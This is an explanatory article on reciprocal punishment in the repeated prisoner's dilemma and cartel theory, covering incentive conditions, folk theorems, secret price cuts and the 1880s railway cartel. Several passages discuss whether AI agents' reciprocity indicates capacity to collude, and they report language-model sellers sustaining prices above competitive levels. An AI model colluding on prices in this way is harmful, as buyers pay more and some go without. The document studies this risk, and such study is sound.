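# Reciprocal punishment in cooperation and cartels, and what reciprocity in AI agents says about collusion

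## The repeated game shared by cooperators and cartels

Reciprocal punishment means responding to a partner's breach of cooperation with an action that harms the partner. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, it is the standard explanation of how self-interested parties can keep a promise that no court enforces. Two colleagues who trade favours may rely on it, and so may two companies that keep their prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own. Economists call the companies' arrangement collusion, and a group of sellers who collude by agreement a cartel.

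Software now makes some of these choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count that found more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had already automated their pricing. More recently, researchers have given similar tasks to AI agents built on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent that returns cooperation for cooperation and punishes bad faith sounds like both a good partner and a competent cartel member, because partners and cartel members play the same repeated game.

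### One game, two stories

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice and without being able to make binding promises. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

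If the other player cooperates, you earn 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more either way, and the other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone.

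Any game with this ranking of the four payoffs has the same trap. The usual definition of a prisoner's dilemma also requires that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here turn-taking would average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

The players could also be two sellers of similar goods who each set a high or low price for the week. If both charge the high price, they share the buyers at a good margin. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the buyers and leaves the other with almost nothing. If both cut, they share the buyers at a thin margin. Profits, in thousands, might look like this:

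| | Seller B: high price | Seller B: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A: high price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller A: low price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pricing game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection, the move that brings an immediate gain at the partner's expense. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) model price competition this way in *The Illusion of Collusion*. Dividing the payoffs in the table above by five gives their version, in which a lone undercutter earns 1, its victim earns 0, two firms that price high earn 0.6 each, and two that price low earn 0.2 each. Conversely, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, describe the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a pricing game with two actions, and collusion as a form of cooperation in which punishment deters deviations.

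The two-price version of the dilemma leaves out the size of a price cut. A real seller can cut its price by one per cent or by half, and can answer a rival's cut with a smaller or a larger one.

### What repetition changes

Game theorists call the single round the stage game, and a series of such rounds a repeated game. Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has any reason to cooperate in the tenth, because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this, so the ninth round can't affect the tenth, and they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

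In an open-ended game, by contrast, you can do better by cooperating. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever, defecting today earns you 5 now and 1 in every later round, while continuing to cooperate earns you 3 in every round. The totals are level at 6 after two rounds. After three, the cooperator leads by 9 to 7, and the lead grows by 2 with every further round. In the market, a seller who undercuts the others makes a large profit for one week and then faces a price war.

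Axelrod gives two reasons why later rounds count for less than the present one. Players value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and the relationship may end before the payoff arrives. The discount factor reflects both. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The threat of punishment deters defection only if the discount factor is high enough.

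In Axelrod's account, cooperation does not require goodwill, and it depends more on the durability of the relationship than on trust. The players need not be rational or even aware that they are making choices. Axelrod applied the theory to bacteria, which respond to what neighbouring organisms do, and it could plausibly apply to a pricing program as well.

Repetition also does not make cooperation inevitable. If your partner will defect in every round whatever you do, your best reply is to defect in every round too, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game no matter how patient the players are.

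### Three ways to answer the last round

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that fixes a move for every situation the players might reach. Many of the strategies that matter here depend only on the previous round, which can have four outcomes. Three of these strategies recur throughout the research on cooperation and on pricing. All three open with cooperation. In the one-round-memory forms that Kasberger and colleagues use, they continue as follows.

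| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| You cooperated, other defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| You defected, other cooperated | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

A player using tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, regardless of their own last move. A seller who follows this strategy charges this week whatever the rival charged last week.

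Trigger strategies cooperate until a defection occurs and then punish, either for a set number of rounds or for ever. Grim trigger, the harshest of them, punishes for ever. As the table shows, it needs only one round of memory because it defects after any round that contained a defection, including its own, so each punishment triggers the next.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). This means it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) call it Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. In their evolutionary simulations, it had two advantages over tit-for-tat: it can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits partners who cooperate unconditionally. The table shows both. If one of two sellers using this rule cuts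 its price by accident, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one (the bottom row). If a seller using it accidentally undercuts a rival who never responds, it earns 5 and keeps undercutting (the third row).

### Measuring how far prices have risen

Outside the two-price table, sellers choose from a range of prices, and economists use two of them as benchmarks. The competitive price is what sellers would set in equilibrium if they met only once. The monopoly price is what would give them the largest joint profit. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. When sellers offer slightly different goods, even the competitive price is above cost. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, the margin of price over cost was about 47 per cent at the competitive price and roughly twice that under perfect collusion.

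To say how far sellers have travelled from one point to the other, the same economists used a simple ratio, which later sections call the collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the sellers do as well as a single monopolist would. In the two-seller table, the competitive profit is 1 and the best joint outcome gives each seller 3, so sellers who average 2.6 over many weeks score (2.6 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.8. Calvano and colleagues had two learning programs with no prior information about the market compete, finding their prices by trial and error, until their behaviour settled. The programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

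The index measures profit, not how the sellers earned it. Two sellers who took turns undercutting each other would average 2.5 each and score 0.75, without ever charging the high price at the same time. Calvano and colleagues therefore do not treat high prices as proof of collusion. Like most economists who work on the subject, they reserve the term "collusion" for high prices that rest on a reward-punishment scheme, in which sellers respond to high prices with high prices and to price cuts with temporary low prices. Without such a scheme, a seller may be charging a high price only because it has not noticed that a cut would raise its profit.

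Collusion can be explicit or tacit. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, define explicit collusion as an agreement among competitors that relies on communication or on payments between them. For example, Canadian petrol retailers telephoned one another to agree on pump prices and when to raise them. In tacit collusion, sellers reach supracompetitive prices without agreement or communication, by watching what the others charge. Green and colleagues give the textbook case of two petrol stations that can see each other's prices and change their own at once, so each can respond immediately if the other cuts its price. The distinction matters legally because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and sellers who have merely adapted to each other may not have made any agreement.

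### How two literatures arrived at the same place

Axelrod, a political scientist, wanted to know when cooperation can arise among egoists without a central authority, and he held a computer tournament to find out. Game theorists from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs. Axelrod added one that moved at random and had each program play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Sixty-two arrived from six countries, some of them attempts to improve on tit-for-tat. Rapoport resubmitted the original, and it won again.

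Axelrod traced the success of the better programs to four properties: they did not defect first, they retaliated when provoked, they forgave afterwards, and they behaved simply enough for the other side to understand them. He also proved that no strategy, including tit-for-tat, is best against every partner when the future matters enough, because the best reply to a partner who always defects differs from the best reply to one who punishes a defection for ever. Tit-for-tat won against the programs entered, but a different field could have produced a different winner.

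He also reported the average score per move, 2.10 in the first tournament and 2.60 in the second, and placed each on the scale from 1 (mutual defection) to 3 (mutual cooperation). The collusion index, which researchers applied to pricing programs decades later, uses the same arithmetic. On that index the first tournament scores 0.55 and the second 0.80, which would indicate a fairly high degree of collusion if the entrants were shops.

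Economists had started earlier, with cartels. Stigler (1964) assumed that the few sellers in a concentrated market wish to collude, and asked why they so often fail. He argued that the agreement is hard to police, since each member gains from secretly cutting its price. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, then applied the repeated game ("supergame" is an older word for it). His sellers keep to a profitable arrangement because a breach would send all of them back to the competitive outcome, which is the logic of grim trigger. He also let the players discount the future, which most theorists of repeated games did not do at the time, as Fudenberg and Maskin observed in 1986.

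Such results are called folk theorems. In the standard one for sellers, some equilibria of the repeated game yield the monopoly outcome if the sellers are patient enough. Green and colleagues point out that colluding sellers must first arrive at a common arrangement and then sustain it, and that a folk theorem covers only the second step. It gives no reason to expect that sellers will choose the strategies that lead to monopoly profits over the many others available, or that they could find those strategies without talking.

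### The buyer, and the question about AI agents

The literatures on cooperation and cartels describe the same strategies but judge them in opposite ways because cartels harm buyers, whose payoffs appear in neither table. When two players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 6. If the game affects nobody else, the extra 4 points are pure gain. In a market, the sellers' extra profit comes from buyers, who pay more for what they still purchase, and some buyers go without.

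Axelrod's everyday examples of cooperation include a firm that keeps its prices high in the expectation that its one large rival will do likewise, "at the expense of the consumer". He suggested applying the theory in reverse to prevent this sort of cooperation, and advised antitrust authorities to worry less about secret meetings and more about the conditions that encourage collusion. In the competition for American military aircraft, for example, firms that specialised in planes for either the Air Force or the Navy kept meeting the same rival in the final round. He wanted the government to reduce this specialisation so that any two firms would meet less often and have less future cooperation to protect.

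Researchers can measure an AI agent's reciprocity as its rate of cooperation after the other player has cooperated minus its rate after the other player has defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1. Agents that always cooperate or always defect score 0, because they don't respond to what the other player does. Tit-for-tat can also keep prices high, which raises the question of whether a high score in a dilemma game is a sign that the agent could collude if a company let it set prices.

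An agent's capacity to collude is different from its propensity to collude. It has the capacity if, with a suitable partner and a long enough future, it can keep prices above the competitive level by making price cuts unprofitable. Its propensity is how readily it does this in the markets and under the instructions it actually encounters. For example, suppose two sellers each open with the low price and then copy the other's last price. Each would score 1 for reciprocity against a partner who varied its moves, and each could sustain a high price with a partner patient enough to charge it in both of the first two rounds and then match the seller's last price. But when paired with each other, they charge the low price forever, and their collusion index is 0. A reciprocity score might therefore be good evidence that an agent has one of the skills a cartel needs, but poor evidence about the prices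 buyers will pay.

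## When the threat of punishment is strong enough

A threat of retaliation keeps a partner cooperating only if the partner gives enough weight to later rounds. Under grim trigger, the required weight can be found with simple algebra.

### The incentive condition

Write δ for the discount factor. A payoff one round away counts for δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away for δ², and so on. If both players use grim trigger and neither defects, each earns the cooperation payoff in every round, which is worth

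cooperation payoff × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = cooperation payoff ÷ (1 − δ)

A player who defects earns the deviation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round:

deviation payoff + δ × punishment payoff ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

cooperation payoff ≥ (1 − δ) × deviation payoff + δ × punishment payoff

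and solving for δ gives the incentive condition:

δ ≥ (deviation payoff − cooperation payoff) ÷ (deviation payoff − punishment payoff)

The top of the fraction is the defector's one-time gain, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round. In Axelrod's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 5 − 3 = 2 and the later loss is 3 − 1 = 2 per round, so the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5.

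The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* applies these payoffs to two building firms that bid for a city's contracts. Each contract is followed by another with probability δ, so the firms can expect 1 ÷ (1 − δ) contracts in total, or two at a threshold of 0.5. Against a grim-trigger rival, a firm that always bids high averages 3 per contract. A firm that always undercuts averages 4 if δ is 0.25, but only 2 if δ is 0.75.

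No other strategy can sustain unbroken mutual cooperation in this game below 0.5. A player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment can push the payoff lower than grim trigger does.

### Tit-for-tat needs a more patient partner

Under tit-for-tat, a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the partner retaliates. You can therefore alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next. Over each pair of rounds, alternating is worth 5 and steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ, so cooperation is at least as good only if δ is 2/3 or more.

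Defecting forever against tit-for-tat yields the same payoff as against grim trigger, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it. Alternating between defection and cooperation is more tempting, so it determines how high the discount factor must be for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.6, grim trigger would deter you from defecting but tit-for-tat would not, even though tit-for-tat has a perfect reciprocity score of 1.

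### A price cut in a market with four sellers

The same condition applies to prices, but the deviation payoff now depends on how far the seller cuts. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives a convenient market to work with, a four-firm version of the one in which Calvano and colleagues tested their learning programs. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and each seller's share of potential buyers is

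share = exp((2 − own price) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [sum of the same term over all four sellers + 1]

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. This is logit demand, in which a cheaper seller attracts more buyers but never all of them. Each firm earns 0.0815 at the competitive price of 1.331 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.054. The share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from under 2 per cent at the competitive price to about 24 per cent at the monopoly price.

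Suppose three firms hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts to 1.60. Each of the three contributes exp(−0.216) ≈ 0.806 to the sum, which makes 2.417 together, and the option of buying nothing adds 1. The undercutter's own term is exp(1.6) ≈ 4.953. Its share is therefore 4.953 ÷ (4.953 + 3.417) ≈ 0.592, and its profit is 0.60 × 0.592 ≈ 0.355. Putting this into the incentive condition gives

(0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

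Other cuts give lower thresholds.

| Undercutter's price | Share of buyers | Profit that round | Discount factor needed to deter the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.23 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.316 | 0.49 |
| 1.60 | 0.59 | 0.355 | 0.56 |
| 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.342 | 0.54 |
| 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.268 | 0.36 |

The most profitable cut, very close to 1.60, is the hardest to deter, so 0.56 is the threshold for the market. Models that allow only two prices can leave out that cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models sellers who choose between a collusive price and the competitive one, so the only possible cut is to the competitive price. In Lee's market, that restriction would lower the threshold to 0.36 and make collusion look much easier than it is.

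Sellers whose patience falls short of the 0.56 threshold can collude below the monopoly price. If all four charge 1.80, each earns about 0.180. A seller's most profitable price cut, to roughly 1.50, would earn it about 0.245, and the threshold drops to 0.40. The collusion index at 1.80 is still 0.82, so the sellers would keep most of the monopoly gain with much less patience.

### More sellers, more temptation

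If the sellers' goods are identical, a tiny price cut captures the whole market. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through this case. With *n* sellers sharing a collusive profit equally, each earns 1/n of it per round. An undercutter takes all of it once, after which competition drives every seller's profit to zero. The condition becomes

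δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 0) = 1 − 1/n

An extra seller shrinks each firm's share, so each firm has more of the market to steal and less future profit to lose by stealing it. Unequal shares make collusion harder to sustain, because a seller with share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. The smallest member of a cartel therefore sets the threshold. In a two-firm market, a firm with a 20 per cent share needs a discount factor of 0.8, while an equal partner would need 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues add that market shares usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality, so the shares themselves may not be the obstacle to collusion.

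When buyers see the goods as different, a price cut attracts fewer of them. The last column below repeats the calculation for Lee's demand formula with two to five sellers.

| Sellers | Threshold, identical goods | Threshold, Lee's demand formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

These thresholds are less demanding than they look, because a round lasts only as long as it takes sellers to change their prices. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if patience depends only on the interest rate, two sellers of identical goods can collude at any rate up to 100 per cent per round, and three at any rate up to 50 per cent. A seller that reprices weekly and faces 10 per cent annual interest has a discount factor of about 0.998. Under the 1 − 1/n rule, taken literally, more than 500 such sellers could collude. Real cartels of that size would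 surely fail for other reasons, such as difficulty agreeing on a common price or noticing who had cut it. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking markets by how easily sellers could collude than for predicting where they will.

Keppo and colleagues compared the theory with language-model sellers, which they told to maximise profit over a long or a short horizon. Two patient sellers settled about 22 per cent above the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones settled at roughly the competitive price. The markup was 36 per cent with three patient sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The drop from three to five fits the theory, but the rise from two to three appears not to. A possible explanation for the rise is that a third seller can widen the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, as it does under Lee's formula, so a larger markup needn't mean a larger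 share of the monopoly gain.

Collusion is stable only if even the least patient seller meets the condition. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with a short-sighted one, the markup fell to 10 per cent. Grim trigger predicts a complete collapse if the short-sighted seller is too impatient to meet the condition, so the models matched the direction of the predicted effect more closely than its size.

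### The folk theorem and its many equilibria

The incentive condition covers one arrangement, in which everyone cooperates in every round. Folk theorems extend the argument to many others. Friedman's version applies to any average payoffs that the players could reach and that give each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers those payoffs. Players keep to it because deviating would trigger a permanent return to the stage-game equilibrium.

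Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, widened the range of payoffs. Their lower limit is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, the same as mutual defection, so the two versions give the same range. In a market like Lee's, rivals can push a seller below its competitive profit by undercutting it, so they can punish it more harshly than by returning to competition.

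With three or more players, the wider theorem can fail unless the payoffs vary enough that players who carry out a punishment can be rewarded. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive the same payoff as each other, so nobody can punish one of them without punishing all three.

The theorem allows some odd arrangements, including ones in which one player exploits the other. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, suppose you cooperate in every round and your partner defects in every second one. Your partner averages 4 and you average 1.5. That is still better than the 1 you would get from permanent mutual defection, and grim trigger can hold both of you to the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.84.

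Taking turns is much easier to sustain. If you and your partner alternate as the lone defector, the player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0 now and 5 in the next round. Breaking the arrangement would earn that player 1 in every round. Over two rounds, taking turns is worth 5δ and breaking the arrangement is worth 1 + δ, so a discount factor of 0.25 is enough. Two sellers too impatient to hold a high price together could still take turns undercutting each other, which scores 0.75 on the collusion index.

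Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues write that, in markets, the theory gives little basis for predicting whether an industry will coordinate on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one.

Kasberger and colleagues describe a measure of how confident you must be in your partner before cooperation is worth the risk, called the basin of attraction of always-defect. It assumes that your partner will play either grim trigger or always-defect, and gives the highest probability of grim trigger at which defecting is still your best choice. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game it equals (1 − δ) ÷ (3δ − 1) once δ reaches 0.5. At 0.5 you would have to be certain that your partner will play grim trigger. At 0.6 a 50 per cent chance is enough, and at 0.75 a 20 per cent chance is enough. Only just meeting the incentive condition is therefore a weak reason to expect cooperation.

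Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about whether the other player is rational can stop the backward reasoning that rules out cooperation when the final round is known. Suppose each player has a slight chance of being a "crazy" type that cooperates until someone defects and then punishes even when doing so is against its own interest. In a long enough game, even a fully rational player will cooperate until near the end, because defecting early would give up the chance of a long run of cooperation with a crazy partner. But different kinds of irrationality can produce almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, so the doubt restores cooperation without narrowing the predictions.

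### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Retaliation must hurt enough to deter a price cut, but sellers must also want to carry it out after the cut. Game theorists test the second requirement with subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that follow a mistake or a breach. According to *Repeated games* (2005), a University of Helsinki lecture, to check this one need only confirm that no player can gain at any point by changing one move and then returning to the strategy.

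Grim trigger passes if players also respond to their own defections. After a breach, both defect forever, and a player who cooperated alone would earn 0 instead of 1 without changing what the other does. According to the lecture, the strategy fails if each player punishes only the other's defections, because the original defector is then supposed to resume cooperating but has no reason to, since the other player will never cooperate again.

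Tit-for-tat generally fails to make retaliation both an effective deterrent and worth carrying out. Suppose you and your partner both follow tit-for-tat after your partner defects once by accident. You defect in response while your partner copies your earlier cooperation, then you swap roles, and this continues indefinitely. Your payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. If you overlook the accident instead, you both return to 3 per round. Retaliating is worthwhile only if 5 is at least 3 + 3δ, where δ is the discount factor, so δ can be at most 2/3. Deterring the initial defection requires δ to be at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

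Even at that value, tit-for-tat isn't subgame perfect. After a round of mutual defection, both players are supposed to keep defecting and earn 1 each per round. If one cooperated once instead, that player's payoffs would cycle 0, 5, 0, 5, which is better if δ is above 0.25. But a player who has just exploited a cooperator is supposed to accept the same cycle as punishment, and will do so only if δ is at least 0.25. Both requirements hold only when δ is exactly 0.25, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect.

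Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly when tit-for-tat is a subgame perfect equilibrium. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, it is one only if the discount factor δ is exactly 0.5, in which case every sequence of moves against tit-for-tat earns the same. They call such an equilibrium accidental because a slight change in the discount factor eliminates it. They also proved that when at least one player's strategy depends only on the other's past moves, the only pair of strategies that remains subgame perfect across a range of discount factors is for both players to always defect.

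This objection to tit-for-tat assumes that players can reconsider their threats. A pricing program with a fixed rule to copy its rival's last price will carry out the threat even when doing so is unprofitable, for as long as its owner leaves it running. An agent that makes a new decision each round will carry out a threat only if it is worth doing at the time.

Win-stay, lose-shift takes both players' last moves into account and can pass the test. Its punishment lasts a single round, so with Axelrod's payoffs a defector earns 5 + δ over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ. Deterrence would require a discount factor of 1, which is out of reach. In general the threshold is

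δ ≥ (deviation payoff − cooperation payoff) ÷ (cooperation payoff − punishment payoff)

The threshold falls below 1 only if twice the cooperation payoff exceeds the sum of the deviation and punishment payoffs, the condition given in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012). With Axelrod's payoffs the two are equal (2 × 3 = 5 + 1), so the threshold is exactly 1. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be 1/3. Players would then lose nothing by carrying out the punishment, because cooperating during the punishment round earns 0 instead of 1 and brings on another such round.

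The threat of punishment is also weaker when the punishment is delayed. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) examines a form of win-stay, lose-shift that responds to the round before last. Because the punishment arrives two rounds after the defection, its weight is δ² instead of δ, and the threshold for δ becomes the square root of the usual one. With a cooperation payoff of 4, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.58.

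The table applies the conditions above to the payoffs in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, and shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50, and the cooperator earns 12. Each player earns 25 if both defect, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperate. For tit-for-tat, the table gives the discount factor that deters a first defection, ignoring whether the threat of punishment is credible.

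| Game | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | never |
| Reward of 32 | 0.72 | 0.90 | never |
| Reward of 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Reward of 48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Almost any punishment is enough to deter defection when cooperation pays well, but a single round of punishment can't deter any player, however patient, when cooperation pays only a little more than mutual defection.

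*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) studies two players who learn by taking turns finding the best reply to each other, using fixed rules that depend only on the previous round. If both end up with the same rule and neither can improve on it, that rule must be always-defect, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. Tit-for-tat, the strategy best known for reciprocity, is not among these, so a learning agent could sustain high prices without adopting it.

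## Detecting a defection or a secret price cut

The thresholds in the previous section assume that everyone sees a defection when it happens and can punish it in the next round. Sellers often can't, because a discount that a rival agrees by phone with one large customer never appears on a price list. The other sellers notice only that some orders have stopped coming, which also happens for innocent reasons.

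### Bad luck or a rival's discount

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a seller's problem of detecting secret price cuts to a dice game in which you should lose about 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 is weak evidence of cheating, because it would happen with a fair die about one time in twelve. Losing 40 rounds out of 100 would happen by chance about one time in fifty, and losing 400 out of 1,000 practically never would.

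Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, first considered whether rivals would hear about a discount from customers. If each customer who receives one has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a seller who offers it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. Colluding sellers will therefore tend to keep to the agreed price with small buyers and secretly discount for large ones. Gossip is poor evidence of a discount, however, because buyers learn to keep quiet if sellers withdraw discounts once word gets out, and some buyers invent offers to see whether a rival will match them.

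Stigler therefore treated the movement of customers as the main evidence of secret price cuts. A secret discount is pointless unless it wins business, so a successful one must change some firm's sales.

Suppose you have ten customers, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying for another round. You lose one on average, but you will lose two or more in about 26 per cent of rounds even if nobody cheats. If you had 100 such customers, you would lose ten on average, and you would lose 20 or more by chance only about once in 500 rounds. In Stigler's model, the extra sales that a cheat can win unnoticed shrink roughly with the square root of the number of buyers.

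Sellers can also detect cheating by pooling their sales figures. Stigler calculated that, with ten sellers, 100 buyers and the same customer loyalty, a cheat could raise its sales by about half before any rival had grounds for suspicion, by taking about 5 per cent of its normal sales from each of the other nine. If the nine rivals combined their information, the cheat could raise its sales by only about 29 per cent before they had grounds for suspicion.

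The theory also predicts that governments are more exposed to collusion when they open sealed bids in public and identify each bidder's price, because this gives a cartel ideal information for detecting price cuts. Cheating is harder to detect in private construction, where the large buyers are different each time. A seller that loses a contract there has no record of the buyer's loyalty to help it judge whether a rival secretly cut its price.

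Stigler's evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. Across eight steel products in 1939, average discounts were largest for the products whose prices varied most between buyers, which he took as a sign that poor information encourages price cuts. But if some buyers pay the list price and others get a discount, bigger discounts will usually make prices vary more anyway.

### Price wars that nobody caused

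Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out an answer to what sellers should do about a suspicion they can't confirm, though for a slightly different market from Stigler's. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, Stigler's sellers can see how much their rivals sell but not at what price, while Green and Porter's see the market price but not how much each rival produces.

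Green and Porter's firms sell identical goods, and each chooses how much to produce. The price depends on their total output and on demand, which fluctuates in ways that no firm observes directly. A low price could mean that a rival has overproduced or that buyers wanted less that week. The cartel follows a simple rule:

1. Each firm produces its share of a restricted output, which keeps the price high.
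2. The firms fix a trigger price in advance and carry on as long as the market price doesn't fall below it.
3. If the price does fall below it, every firm switches to its competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
4. The firms then go back to the restricted output until the next time the price falls too far.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The arrangement holds if

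one-time gain from cheating ≤ increase in the chance of a war × cost of a war

The two-price game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate this, with the payoffs treated as averages over good and bad weeks and a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose weak demand starts a price war in 2.5 per cent of the weeks in which both sellers comply, and a price cut raises that chance to 25 per cent. A six-week war lowers each seller's payoff by about 8.9 points in present value. The expected loss from a cut is then 0.225 × 8.9, or just over 2, which is enough to cancel the gain of 2, but a five-week war would be too short to do so.

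| Chance of war after a cut | Chance of war without a cut | Shortest war that deters cuts | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 weeks | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 6 weeks | 0.87 |
| 15% | 2.5% | 15 weeks | 0.73 |
| 10% | 2.5% | No war is long enough | 0 |

As detection gets worse, the sellers need longer price wars and lose more of their profit to false alarms. In the last row, a cut still makes a price war four times as likely, but even a permanent war wouldn't deter the cut.

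No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and each can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that a low price came from weak demand. They still start a price war because if they didn't respond to low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. No firm gains by staying out of the price war, since competitive output is its best reply to rivals who are producing competitively.

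Economists had usually interpreted repeated price collapses as repeated failed attempts to collude, and some concluded that regulators did not need to intervene. Green and Porter showed that a working cartel could produce the same pattern. They thought such a complicated scheme would most naturally start with an explicit agreement, although a tacit one was logically possible.

Hidden actions can make collusion harder even without false alarms. In an example from an MIT economics course, Orzach (2022), *Problem Set 5 Solutions*, the price can fall below a certain level only if one of two firms has overproduced. Price wars therefore never start by mistake, but slight overproduction rarely pushes the price that low. A discount factor of about 0.53 can sustain full collusion if the firms learn the state of demand after each round, but deterring even slight overproduction takes about 0.97 if they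 never learn it.

### The railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for these switches between collusion and price war in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal at the time and set official rates and market shares. The data cover 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886, during which the official rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds.

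Rates could fall without a price war, for example when the Great Lakes thawed and ships competed for the grain. Porter therefore estimated demand and pricing together and let the pricing equation switch between a collusive state and a competitive one. He then tested whether changes in demand and cost could explain the data without any switching, and rejected that hypothesis.

Trade journals and newspapers had reported when the cartel was colluding, but Porter doubted their reliability and inferred the collusive weeks from the data. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, count 246 collusive weeks by his method and 203 by the press reports. In their replication of his analysis, rates for a given volume of grain were about 87 per cent higher in collusive weeks using his classification and 44 per cent higher using the press reports.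 Orzach, also using the press reports, gets 54 per cent for a given volume, and 24 per cent in a linear version that lets volume adjust. The evidence that prices switched is therefore better than the evidence on how much collusion raised them.

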